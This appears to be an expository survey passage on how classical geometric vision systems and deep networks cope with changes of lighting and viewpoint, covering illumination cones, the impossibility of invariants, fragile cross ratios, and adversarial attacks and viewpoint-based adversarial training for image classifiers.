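Belhumeur and Kriegman conjectured that the cone, although it has thousands of dimensions, is nearly flat, with most of its volume close to a linear subspace (the set of all weighted sums of a few fixed images) that has far fewer dimensions. They checked this on the corner of a cardboard box and on a tennis ball by measuring how much of the variation among the cone's extreme images lay along each successive direction. The variation dropped sharply after the third direction for the box and more slowly for the ball, but in both cases it had shrunk at least a hundredfold within the first fifteen directions.

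Basri and Jacobs (2003) found an explanation using spherical harmonics, which do for functions on a sphere what sines and cosines do for functions on a line. *Nine Points of Light* summarises their result as showing that a nine-dimensional subspace accurately approximates the cone of any convex matte object. The nine dimensions come from one harmonic of degree 0, three of degree 1 and five of degree 2.

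The same count comes out of ordinary algebra. Write c for n · s, with a lamp of strength 1. The awkward part of the brightness formula is max(0, c), which has a kink at zero. The best quadratic approximation to it, averaged over all directions a surface can face, is

max(0, c) ≈ 3/32 + c/2 + 15c²/32

If the normal is (x, y, z), then c is a weighted sum of x, y and z, and c² is a weighted sum of x², y², z², xy, xz and yz. With the constant, that makes ten terms, but one is redundant because x² + y² + z² = 1. Multiplying each of the remaining nine by the albedo at every pixel gives nine fixed images. The lamp affects only the weights of these images, so adding more lamps doesn't require a tenth.

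The quadratic approximation captures 99.2% of the squared brightness, averaged over all surface directions. Without the squared terms, there would be only four images, and they would capture 87.5%. The approximation is least accurate where light just grazes the surface, because the true brightness there is zero and the approximation gives about 9% of the maximum.

For a single viewpoint, fewer than nine images are enough. Earlier measurements had found that images of largely matte objects lie very close to a five-dimensional subspace, and Ramamoorthi derives the best subspace mathematically in *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability*. The nine images partly duplicate one another because the camera sees only the parts of a surface that face it, which cover half of the possible directions. For example, if z is the component of the surface normal toward the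 camera, z and z² rise and fall together over that half.

To recognize objects, the program stores nine images of each one as the columns of a table H. Given a photograph x, it finds the nine weights a for each object that minimize the distance between Ha and x, then picks the object with the smallest distance. The wrong object usually fits badly because a photograph has thousands of pixels and there are only nine weights to adjust. Some weights correspond to no real lighting because they would require negative light. Measuring the distance to the cone instead excludes these weights, but makes the fit harder to compute.

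A program with a full 3D model can calculate the nine images for any pose, because the model specifies the surface normals. In principle, the program could solve for the pose by alignment and then compare the predicted brightness, as well as the edges, with the image.

### No invariant exists for lighting either

All this requires the program to have a model of each object, or several photographs of it. With one photograph and no model, it would need some property of the image that the lighting doesn't affect. *In search of illumination invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proved that no useful property of this kind exists, even for matte objects under a single distant lamp. A similar result holds for viewpoint, but the proof for lighting needs no chain of intermediate objects, because any two images could be pictures of the same object.

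A simple case shows how. Let J be a photograph of a mug and I a photograph of a teapot. We want a surface that looks like J when the lamp is at the camera and like I when the lamp is far off to the left. Let f be the surface's height towards the camera, and f′ its slope from left to right. The brightness under the left-hand lamp is proportional to ρf′, and under the frontal lamp to ρ, with the same factor in both. Dividing one by the other removes the albedo:

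f′ = I / J

The program calculates the slope at every pixel and adds the slopes along each row to get the height. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.3 in I and 0.6 in J, the surface there rises by half a unit for each unit to the right. The albedo then follows from J. Since the surface always rises to the right, no part of it blocks the lamp on the left and casts a shadow that would spoil the construction. The result is an odd, ramp-like relief with a carefully chosen pattern of paint, but it is a legitimate matte object that looks like a mug under one lamp and a teapot under the other.

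Chen and colleagues show that the construction works for almost any two lamp directions. An illumination invariant must give the same value to both pictures of the relief, and hence to the mug and the teapot. The same argument applies to every pair of images, so the invariant must be constant. Moses and Ullman already had a similar result, but their objects could be disconnected patches floating in space, while Chen and colleagues use connected, smooth surfaces. The theorem also holds when light bounces between parts of the object, provided the invariant is continuous.

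Like the viewpoint theorem, this theorem doesn't apply to systems that depend on the objects they have to recognise. So it doesn't rule out recognition with the cone, or a deep network that gives stable answers for the objects it has learned.

### The direction of the gradient

Chen and colleagues proposed using the direction of the image gradient, which is usually, but not always, stable when the lighting changes. At each pixel, the gradient points in the direction in which brightness rises fastest. On a flat painted patch, it always points towards the lighter paint. On a cylinder, it always runs straight across the axis, though a change of lighting can reverse it. On other curved surfaces, it tends to follow the direction in which the surface bends most. For example, if a surface bends four times as sharply in one direction as in the perpendicular one, and the lamp leans equally towards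 both, the gradient lies only 14 degrees from the direction of the sharper bend.

The strength of the image gradient varies greatly with the lighting. Most edge detectors use that strength to decide what counts as an edge, so Chen and colleagues consider edges a poor basis for comparing images taken under different lighting.

To measure how stable the gradient direction is, they put 20 objects, including a telephone, a keyboard and some folded cloth, under a dome with 64 flashes and took 1,280 photographs. They used more than 20 million gradient samples to build a table of how often the direction changes by each angle when the lighting changes. To compare two pictures, the program looks up the probability of the angle between their gradients at each pixel and multiplies these probabilities together. They admit that this wrongly treats neighbouring pixels as independent.

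They tested the measure on ten faces under 45 lightings each, and compared it with published results for other methods. All the methods were perfect while the lamp stayed within 25 degrees of the camera's axis. Beyond that, the error rates were:

| Method | Lamp at 25–50° | Lamp at 50–77° |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of pixel values | 11.7% | 65.0% |
| Distance to a three-dimensional subspace | 1.7% | 12.9% |
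| Cone without cast shadows | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| Gradient direction | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Cone with cast shadows | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gradient method had one training photograph of each person, while the others had all those with the lamp near the front. The gradient method's table of probabilities came from household objects, not faces. The library had only ten people, so the error rates are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how well any of them would do on a large library. The method with the most complete model of how each face responds to light did best.

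### What the theory leaves out

The last two cone results differ only in cast shadows, such as the one a nose throws on a cheek. The basic theory handles surfaces that face away from the lamp, but it assumes the object is convex and so casts no shadows on itself. Most objects aren't convex, but a program that has recovered enough of the shape can work out where the cast shadows fall. *Nine Points of Light* notes that images with cast shadows still lie near a subspace of fairly low dimension, though slightly higher than without them.

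Interreflection, the light that one part of an object reflects onto another, is a subtler problem. Without shadows, the images still lie in a three-dimensional subspace, but that subspace corresponds to a "pseudo-surface" with the wrong normals. Shadows depend on the true normals, so Belhumeur and Kriegman could not say how to build the cone from three photographs. Simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect is often negligible because most surfaces reflect little light.

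Highlights violate the assumption that surfaces are matte. They create image features that don't correspond to the object's shape or colour, as Zickler, Mallick and colleagues point out in *Color Subspaces as Photometric Invariants*. One remedy is to use the differences between a pixel's red, green and blue values. A highlight on plastic or glazed china has the colour of the lamp, so under a white lamp it adds equally to all three values and leaves their differences unchanged. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the differences still vary with the matte shading. The remedy doesn't work for a perfect mirror, which has no matte shading to measure because its image depends entirely on its surroundings.

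The theory also assumes that every light source is so far away that its light reaches all parts of the object from the same direction and with the same strength. A desk lamp beside a mug violates this assumption, because the near side gets more light than the far side, and from a different angle. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of patterned light from a movie projector, which can make any object that isn't completely black show any picture. Attackers have since used projected light against deep networks. A model can predict how an object will look under new lighting only if it rules out this kind of light.

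## How did the classical systems behave when an image changed slightly?

A geometric descriptor is exactly invariant only if the points used to compute it are exact. A program measures those points in a noisy image made of pixels, so its answer also depends on how much small measurement errors change the descriptor. Such errors can greatly change the cross ratio, a viewpoint-invariant number computed from four points on a line.

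### One pixel and the cross ratio

In one photograph of the flat bar taken at a slant, the marks at 0, 1, 2 and 3 fall at 0, 50, 66.7 and 75 pixels. Their cross ratio is 1.333. If the program places the third mark one pixel too far to the right, it calculates a cross ratio of 1.277, and if it places the mark one pixel too far to the left, it calculates 1.397.

For a small error in the third mark, C, the fractional change in the cross ratio per pixel is

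AB / (AC × BC)

which here is 50 / (66.7 × 16.7), or 4.5%. If the camera moves back until the bar looks half as long, all three distances halve and the figure doubles to 9%. A one-pixel error then gives 1.226 or 1.470. The closer together the points are in the image, the less the program can trust the result.

The library in the earlier example also held a bar with marks at 0, 1, 2 and 4 and a cross ratio of 1.5. The halfway point between the two bars' cross ratios is 1.417. An error of 1.3 pixels in one mark is enough to make the program retrieve the wrong bar in the larger photograph, and an error of one pixel is enough in the smaller one. The program can instead retrieve every bar whose cross ratio lies within the likely error, but it then has to check them all. If a library holds 1,000 bars with cross ratios spread evenly between 1 and 2, about 120 lie between 1.277 and 1.397.

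An adversary who could choose the errors would do better than chance. Moving the first and third marks left and the second and fourth right, each by 0.65 of a pixel, takes the larger photograph past the halfway point. Random errors of the same typical size would do so only about one time in 20. This choice of errors is the fast gradient sign method applied to four numbers. For d numbers, choosing the signs can multiply the effect of typical random errors by at most √d, which is 2 for the four numbers here and nearly 400 for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values. Moving a mark also takes a fairly large change to the pixels. Shifting the apparent edge of a black mark on white by 0.65 of a pixel means changing the pixels along that edge by roughly 65% of the contrast.

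Mundy says invariants are sensitive because they use the fewest possible features, which leaves no spare measurements to average out the errors. Alignment has spare measurements, so a pose fitted to 20 edges depends only a little on any one of them. In retrospect, Mundy thinks researchers working on flat objects should have estimated the transformation between model and image from all the features at once, using a method such as RANSAC, which fits many small random samples and keeps the fit that matches the most features. He says they didn't because it was "bad form" for someone who worked on invariance to want to know the transformation.

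### One outline, two animals

The cross ratio changes smoothly, so a small enough error has a small effect. Åström (1994), in *Fundamental difficulties with projective normalization of planar curves*, showed that no useful invariant of whole outlines can have this property.

His result concerns closed curves drawn on a flat surface and seen in full perspective. Two curves are projectively equivalent if a change of viewpoint can turn one into the other. For any finite list of closed curves, however different, there are projectively equivalent curves, one as close as you like to each curve on the list. Two curves are close if every point on either lies near some point on the other and their lengths are nearly equal.

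The construction relies on a perspective map that stretches one small part of a curve and squashes the rest. Take a circle of radius 1 that touches the x-axis at (0, 0) and has its top at (0, 2). For any number n, the map

(x, y) → (2nx / D, 2n²y / D), with D = (n² − 1)y + 2

sends this circle to itself. With n = 100, the point (0.01, 0.00005), which is on the circle and very near the bottom, moves to (0.8, 0.4), well up the side. The point (0.5, 1), in the middle of the figure, ends up about 0.01 from the top.

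The same map can be applied to the outline of a duck, placed where the circle was, with its rounded belly resting on the x-axis. The map stretches a tiny piece of the belly around almost the whole circle and compresses the rest of the duck into a ripple at the top. A similar map turns a rabbit into a near-circle with a ripple somewhere else. A single near-circle can have both ripples. Undoing the duck's map enlarges the duck ripple to full size and shrinks everything else, including the rabbit, to a speck on the belly. Undoing the rabbit's map gives a rabbit with a speck on it. The duck and the rabbit, each with its speck, are therefore two views of the same flat curve.

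An invariant must give both views the same value, v. Suppose it gives the original duck the value 0 and the original rabbit the value 1. Then v is at least 0.5 away from one of them, so the value of either the duck or the rabbit has changed by at least half the difference between their original values. The specks can be as small as we like, so the invariant must jump at one of the original curves. The only invariants that never jump give every curve the same value, which makes them useless for telling curves apart.

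This is an adversarial example for the descriptor, in the sense that altering an outline too slightly for a person to care about can change the output by a large fixed amount. The alteration is small in distance along the drawing surface, but not in pixel values. A real camera may be unable to record such fine ripples, and the viewpoints that turn duck into rabbit are extreme. But the cause is clear in this case. Invariance to every perspective view forces the descriptor to be unstable, so a slightly less invariant one could be more stable.

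Åström also found that continuous invariants exist for affine transformations, which describe how a flat shape changes under weak perspective, so the problem comes from strong perspective. His result doesn't rule out the cross ratio of four marked points, because marked points carry information that a bare outline lacks. It does affect programs that transform each outline into a standard view and then compare the results. One proposal was to use the view in which the outline is most compact, enclosing the most area for its length. Since the circle is the most compact shape and many curves can come arbitrarily close to it, this would make very different objects look alike. Åström proved that no such scheme can be continuous and also give each curve a single standard view. He thought a single standard view was unnecessary, because a program can recognise an object that has several.

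### Edges, groups and false matches

Before a program can compute an invariant or try an alignment, it has to find edges. Most edge detectors keep an edge only if the change in brightness across it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 grey levels out of 255, and one side of a box differs from the table behind it by 21. Darkening the lighter side by one level and lightening the darker side by one reduces the difference to 19, so the whole edge disappears from the program's description of the scene, even though no pixel has changed by more than 1/255 of the full brightness range. Removing an edge with a contrast of 60 would take a change of 20 levels on each side.

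The damage can then spread to grouping. Lowe's formula estimates how many other segments would end near a given endpoint by chance. For segments 50 pixels long and a gap of 5 pixels, it gives about 0.06. If one weak spot breaks each segment into two 25-pixel pieces, the figure rises to 0.25, so the same gap is weaker evidence that two segments belong together. An invariant computed from five lines is even more fragile, because it can't be computed if one line is missing.

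Textured backgrounds cause the opposite problem by producing too many edges. Mundy writes that a complex background and heavy occlusion together could produce so many false hypotheses that even the programs for flat objects would fail. Eric Grimson, who worked on matching models to loose edge fragments, studied the statistics of these errors at length.

A rough calculation shows how quickly accidental matches build up. In the earlier case of ten model points and 100 image points, there are 116 million possible alignments, and each predicts where seven more model points should be. Suppose the image is 500 pixels square and contains only evenly scattered clutter, and all the predictions fall inside it. If the program counts a prediction as confirmed when an image point lies within 5 pixels of it, each prediction has a 3% chance of being confirmed by accident. Because objects are often partly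 hidden, the program might accept an alignment with five of the seven predictions confirmed. It will then find the object about 57 times in an image that doesn't contain it. Widening the tolerance to 10 pixels raises that number to about 40,000. Requiring all seven confirmations at the 5-pixel tolerance lowers it to about 0.003, but the program then misses the object whenever even one model point is hidden.

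The aircraft-recognition program that Mundy built with Dan Thompson worked well with a strict tolerance. When they relaxed the tolerance on the same scene, or required fewer features, it began to "hallucinate" aircraft. One false match came from a bright stretch of sidewalk whose borders happened to line up with the edges of the model's wings. Making the program more tolerant of small errors therefore also made it more likely to report objects that weren't there. Models with more features help, because many features are much less likely to agree by accident, but the image has to show enough of the object.

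### What the systems achieved

The aircraft program detected aircraft with 99% accuracy at airfields, the setting it was designed for. Mundy says this figure came from extensive testing. Airfields make detection easier because the background is fairly plain and little hides the aircraft. Military researchers were willing to model each type of target in detail because the number of weapon and vehicle types is limited. One model of a tank, used with radar images, had thousands of facets. An earlier American project to find submarines and similar targets in aerial photographs was classified, so its recognition rate is unknown.

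For flat objects, such as parts on a factory line, Mundy regards the problem as solved for many practical purposes. By 1995, the best invariant-based systems could reliably recognise about half a dozen 3D objects in somewhat cluttered scenes. Researchers were coming to believe that the results wouldn't improve much without better edge and region detection, a field that had hardly advanced since the early 1980s.

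By then, a rival method recognised objects without geometry, so nobody had to build a model or find edges. SLAM, a program library from Shree Nayar's group, used pictures of each object taken from many viewpoints and under many lightings. It treated each picture as a list of pixel values and compressed the lists to a few dimensions. To recognise an object, it searched a large collection of objects for the stored set of images closest to the new image.

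Supporters of geometry doubted that SLAM would cope when something hid part of the object. In 1996, researchers from both camps compared it with MORSE, the invariant-based system for surfaces of revolution. They photographed such objects at various tilts, with varying amounts hidden. Mundy, who took part, calls the outcome very surprising because there was no clear winner. Both programs coped when a little of the object was hidden and did badly when much of it was. He suggests that SLAM's compression may have smoothed away the disturbance, but says that nobody understood it well. The test used a class of objects chosen to have invariants, so geometry should have done well on it.

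All these systems identified particular rigid objects for which they had a model or a set of pictures. None had to recognise general categories such as dogs or chairs, or choose among thousands of categories as a modern network does. A high score on such a small task isn't comparable with a network's score on a large one, because any method is less likely to confuse two answers when there are fewer to choose from.

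### Attacks on hand-crafted features

Hardly anyone tested the geometric systems against an adversary who searches for the smallest change that makes them fail. Their failures in the 1980s and 1990s occurred on ordinary photographs. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the earliest work on evading classifiers to spam filters. It dates the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear classifiers to 2013, long after most researchers had abandoned explicit models.

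A system may seem robust only because it hasn't been tested against the right attack. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they admitted they could not explain the detector's robustness. They later tried an attack developed by other researchers and found that detectors of this type were vulnerable.

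Researchers have deliberately attacked some hand-crafted features, which are image measurements designed by a person rather than learned by a network. The best known are Lowe's SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). These features contain no 3D model, but of the methods with attack results, they are the most similar to the geometric systems.

SIFT picks out distinctive spots, called keypoints, where a blurred version of the image stands out from its surroundings at some scale. It describes the area around each keypoint with 128 numbers, which record how strongly brightness changes in eight directions in each of 16 cells. Two images match if enough of their descriptions do. In 2009, Hsu, Lu and Pei published a way to erase keypoints by adding a small patch that makes the strongest response equal to the second strongest nearby, so that neither stands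 out. *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (Do, Kijak and colleagues, 2010) tested this attack on a search system holding 100,000 photographs. The attack was applied to 1,000 of them at seven strengths, and the system still found the original every time.

The reason was a side effect that the 2009 paper had not counted. At its highest strength, the attack deleted 871 of an average photograph's 1,034 keypoints, but it also created 605 new ones. These lay so close to the old ones that they had similar descriptions and still matched. The attack also altered the image noticeably, with a typical change of about 6 grey levels averaged over the image and strong local distortion. Do and colleagues warned that their result did not prove SIFT secure, and later work supported their warning. *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* describes attacks that delete keypoints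 and forge new ones at the same time, which hid images from a system with 100,000 photographs. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* reports success on a database of the same size by altering the keypoints' orientations, which changes the descriptions computed from them.

The strongest evidence against hand-crafted features comes from *AdVersarial*, a study of ad-blockers in which Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) attacked seven programs that recognise adverts by how they look. Some used deep networks, one used SIFT, and another used average hashing, which shrinks an image to a fixed size and records for each pixel only whether it is brighter than the mean. The researchers assumed that the attacker could download and inspect the program, and they made changes that people would not notice. They report misleading the detectors with 100% success. With average hashing, a small change can matter because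 a pixel just above the mean needs to lose only a level or two of brightness to flip its bit.

The largest test of HOG is in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, by Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026). HOG divides an image into cells and counts the edge directions in each. To test whether this coarse summary would filter out an attack, they computed adversarial examples for VGG16, a deep network, and gave them to classifiers that used HOG. They tested eight versions of HOG on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel. Accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. The attack used no information about the HOG classifiers, so one aimed directly at them could do more damage. In every case, one large gradient-sign step harmed the classical classifiers more than ten small PGD steps did, perhaps because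 the small steps exploit details specific to VGG16.

These figures need some caution because the HOG classifiers were poor to begin with, at 23% to 41% accuracy in cross-validation on ten classes. Hsain and colleagues also attacked the same images they had trained the classifiers on, so part of the drop may come from the classifiers no longer recognising pictures they had memorised. The final stage of each classifier was learned from data, so the weakness may lie there and not in HOG. Hsain and colleagues cite one study with a more favourable result, in which a system combining HOG and SIFT scored 81% under strong gradient-sign attacks, compared with 70% for a VGG network, but the task was only to tell cats from dogs.

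*SIFT-Graph* (2025) uses SIFT as part of a defence for deep networks, on the grounds that SIFT descriptions change less under small perturbations than raw pixels or network activations do. It illustrates this stability with Gaussian noise. Stability under random noise is weak evidence about changes an attacker chooses, as it was in Szegedy and colleagues' tests with handwritten digits.

None of this tests geometric verification, the step that made alignment selective. The closest evidence is a demonstration in *Kornia* (2019), which describes a software library that makes classical vision methods differentiable, so an attacker can follow their gradients. The demonstration starts with two photographs that don't match and a chosen homography, the transformation relating two views of a flat surface. Gradient descent then alters both photographs until their SIFT keypoints match in a way that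 fits the homography. *A survey on Kornia* (2020) shows matches that survived a RANSAC check, so requiring the matches to agree on one transformation did not stop the attack. This is only one example, and the attacker could change both images, whereas someone attacking an alignment program would usually have no access to the stored model.

To make an alignment program report an aircraft on empty concrete, an attacker would need to add edges where the model predicts them. With a threshold of 20 grey levels, that means changing the image by about 10 levels on each side of each line, slightly more than the larger limit in the HOG study. The result would be a faint drawing of an aircraft, which a person might well notice.

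## How well do deep networks recognise objects under new viewpoints and lighting?

How stable a network's answers are under changes in viewpoint or lighting has to be measured. Since 2018 researchers have mostly used computer graphics for this, because a renderer can change only an object's pose or only the lighting. The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the views. They can sample views at random, which gives the average accuracy over part of an object's orbit, or search for views that cause errors. A network can do well on random views but badly on those found by a search, just as it can cope with random noise but fail under a gradient-sign attack.

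### Random poses

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, one for each of 30 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Twenty were vehicles and ten were street objects such as traffic lights. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It scored 83% on 36 ordinary upright views of each object and 77% on real photographs, so the artificial look of the renderings can't explain much of its later failure.

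They then drew random poses, allowing any rotation and any position that kept the object's centre in the picture. For the median object, the network labelled it correctly in only 3.09% of these poses.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because random positions include many in which a bus is small and far away, and the network's correct answers came mostly from objects near the camera. Its confidence was also usually low when it was wrong, with a median of 0.21, against 0.41 when it was right. However, distance can't explain all the errors, because the network did far better on ball-shaped objects, which Alcorn and colleagues tested separately. A ball looks much the same whichever way it is turned, so orientation probably causes many of the errors on buses and fire trucks.

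A second experiment changed one number at a time. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses that the network had labelled correctly, and tried 100 new values for each of the six pose parameters. The medians were:

| What changed | Changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
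| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of apparent area |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

The starting poses were random poses that the network classified correctly. Since it got so few right, many of these were probably near the edge of the range it could recognise, where a small turn can cause an error. The 8-degree figure therefore doesn't measure how far a bus can be tipped from its ordinary front view before the network fails.

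Alcorn and colleagues also report that almost all the poses that Inception-v3 confidently mislabelled fooled other networks too, with 99.9% of them fooling AlexNet. But AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong anyway, so this is weak evidence about whether the two networks share particular weaknesses. The poses fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, 75.5% of the time.

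"Strike (with) a Pose" suggests two explanations for these errors. People photograph objects from a few standard angles, so ImageNet may lack the other views, or networks may be fragile even close to the views they know. Retraining AlexNet with misclassified renderings of the 30 objects added to its training photographs reduced its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise the 30 objects from nearly every side, but with only one 3D model per class, it had little basis for recognising other objects of the same class in unusual poses.

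The experiment provides less evidence about lighting. Alcorn and colleagues tested three brightness levels but always kept the lamp directly overhead. Accuracy for a typical object varied by at most 2.29 percentage points across the three levels, but it was already near 3% and could hardly have fallen much further.

### When the training set covers every view

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network trained evenly on all views would still fail on some of them. They used about half a million renderings of objects from 11 categories, with 1,000 renderings of each 3D model. Ten numbers described the camera's position, aim, upward direction and field of view. Each scene had one to four lamps, each described by eleven numbers. The researchers drew all these values at random from fixed ranges, without favouring any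 viewpoint or colour of light. Every object had the same plain material and background, so colour and background gave no clue to the category.

ResNet18, a small convolutional network, scored 75% on new images from the same ranges. A vision transformer (ViT), which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another, scored 58%. Each network failed about equally often across the ranges, with no clear pattern in its errors, whereas people are known to find unusual viewpoints and upside-down objects harder.

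Madan and colleagues then looked for errors close to images that a network had labelled correctly. Their method, CMA-Search, is an evolution strategy: it tries a batch of nearby settings, favours those that bring the network closest to an error, and samples again around them. It never leaves the ranges used in training. In this table, the size of each change is a percentage of the range of the settings:

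| Network | Errors found by moving the camera | Average change | Errors found by changing the light | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeIT (a transformer), distilled | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

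The designs of the anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks make them less sensitive to shifts of the 2D image. They were also more robust to camera movements than the ordinary ResNet18, but the search still succeeded against them about half the time.

All the errors in the table lie in ranges that the training set covered evenly, so missing or under-represented views can't explain them. The training set could still be too sparse. A scene with one lamp has 21 settings, and even dividing each setting's range into just two halves gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations. The training set had only 1,000 images of each object, so it left out most of these combinations.

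Madan and colleagues examined the effect of more data on a much simpler problem. Each example was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Small networks classified over 99% of new examples correctly, yet the search found errors within the permitted ranges when it started from nearly any example they had classified correctly.

A linear classifier shows how that can happen, although the networks were not linear. Suppose each example has 100 numbers, and the classifier adds 80 of them, subtracts the other 20, and compares the result with 900. The first class gives results near 0, with a standard deviation of about 58, and the second gives results near 1,800. Random tests will almost never find a mistake. But if the first 80 numbers are all 10 and the other 20 are all −10, the result is 1,000 and the classifier picks the wrong class, even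 though every number is within the first class's range. The error occurs because 20 of the weights have the wrong sign, which random training examples almost never reveal.

With enough training data, the networks in this simple problem became robust. The amount needed grew almost a hundredfold when the number of dimensions rose from 20 to 100, and with 500 dimensions even ten million examples were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the errors found by the search to 100,000 ordinary examples made no difference. Robustness also depended heavily on a network's random starting weights. Retraining a robust network from different starting weights raised the search's success rate to 99%, while drawing new training data left it at 8%. This might be because training leaves some wrong starting weights uncorrected once the classes are well separated.

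The experiment therefore rules out the simplest data explanation, that networks fail only on kinds of view they haven't been shown, though they may still need far more examples than anyone has given them. The image results are also weaker evidence than those from the simple problem, because a network that gets a quarter of random images wrong has many errors for a search to find. A more accurate network might have fewer nearby.

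The lighting result, 42% for ResNet18, is more informative than the one from Alcorn and colleagues because the lamps moved and changed colour. But it may overstate the problem for ordinary objects. On an object without paint or texture, all the contrast inside the outline comes from the light, whereas a striped mug keeps its stripes when the lamp moves.

### Searching for bad views of real objects

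Both of these studies used ready-made 3D models. To find views of real objects that networks misclassify, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (*ViewFool*, 2022) built a model of each object from about 100 photographs using a neural radiance field, or NeRF. A NeRF is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, which is roughly how opaque the object is at that point.

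To calculate a pixel, the program follows the line of sight through it and samples points along the way. Let α be the fraction of light that a point blocks, which depends on its density. The colour of the i-th point then counts towards the pixel with weight

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁) · αᵢ

The terms in brackets are the fractions of light that the nearer points let through. If the first point blocks 10% of the light and the second blocks 90%, their weights are 0.1 and (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81. Training adjusts the NeRF until its pictures match the photographs. It can then predict views that nobody has photographed. A NeRF is therefore a learned kind of explicit 3D model, but here only the attacker has it, and the classifier receives just the finished picture.

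Let v be the six numbers of the camera's pose, R(v) the picture rendered from that pose, f the classifier and L its loss for the correct label y. ViewFool looks for a distribution p of poses that solves

maximise over p: the average over v drawn from p of L(f(R(v)), y) + λ · H(p)

H is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out p is, and λ is the weight on H. Without H, the search would settle on a single worst pose. Dong and colleagues wanted a region of bad views because a photographer can't reproduce one pose exactly and the NeRF isn't a perfect copy of the object.

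Calculating the gradient through the renderer for a 400-by-400-pixel image would have taken over 300 gigabytes of memory. ViewFool instead renders 50 sample views, shifts the distribution towards views with a higher loss, and repeats this 100 times. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights.

Dong and colleagues first tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects, against ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18. Random views from the permitted range misled the network 54% of the time, compared with 89% for views drawn from ViewFool's distribution. The view at the centre of the distribution misled the network on 98% of the objects, or 91% when they rendered it from the original 3D model instead of the NeRF. A vision transformer did slightly better, with corresponding rates of 48%, 82%, 92% and 88%.

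Much of this weakness appears even when the changes of viewpoint are equivalent to shifting, zooming, cropping and rotating a flat picture. When Dong and colleagues restricted the search to those changes, they still found a view that fooled ResNet-50 for 85% of the objects. Including the other changes of viewpoint raised the rate to 98%. Engstrom and colleagues had already found the weakness to such flat changes using ordinary pictures.

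The researchers filmed eight real objects from around the viewpoints predicted to cause errors, and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for each of seven objects, including a pineapple, a shoe and a school bus. It correctly labelled every frame of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from all sides, like the balls in the earlier study.

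They also built a test set, ImageNet-V, from the views found against ResNet-50. It has 10,000 images of the 100 synthetic objects. Of the 40 classifiers tested, most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of these objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones of the same design. The search targeted only ResNet-50, so the other 39 networks would probably score lower on views chosen to fool them.

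Three of the 40 were versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained at different strengths. All three scored below 50%, though Dong and colleagues plot the scores without stating the numbers. They say that adversarial training did not produce good results, which fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that spatial and pixel robustness are largely separate. If anything, the test favoured the adversarially trained versions, because the search had chosen views that fool the ordinary ResNet-50.

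### Training on the worst views

Adversarial training can also use views instead of pixel changes. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, did this with a method called VIAT. It keeps the min-max form that Mądry and colleagues used, but the inner step now looks for the worst distribution of viewpoints for each object:

minimise over θ: the sum over objects of [ the maximum over p of (the average loss over views drawn from p + λ · H(p)) ]

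where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The outer step trains the classifier on renderings from those views, mixed with ordinary photographs.

ViewFool took eight hours per object, which was the main obstacle. Ruan and colleagues cut this to three minutes with a faster kind of NeRF. They also searched for several separate regions of bad views for each object, because a classifier trained against a single region can simply learn that region. Different sofas had similar bad views, so objects in the same class could share them. After the first round, the program updated the views of only one object per class in each pass through the training data.

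They built a set of 1,000 3D models from 100 ImageNet classes, using nine of every ten for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy on the worst views of the test objects was:

| Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs and renderings from common views | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Photographs and renderings from random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
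| Photographs and renderings from worst views (VIAT) | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Adding random views gave ResNet-50 about half of VIAT's total gain and the transformer about 70% of it, so missing views account for a large part of the failures of networks trained on photographs. Searching for the worst views provided the rest of the gain.

These networks improved on objects they had not seen in training, unlike the retrained AlexNet in Alcorn and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that they trained on nine models per class instead of one, although the two studies also used different networks and ranges of views.

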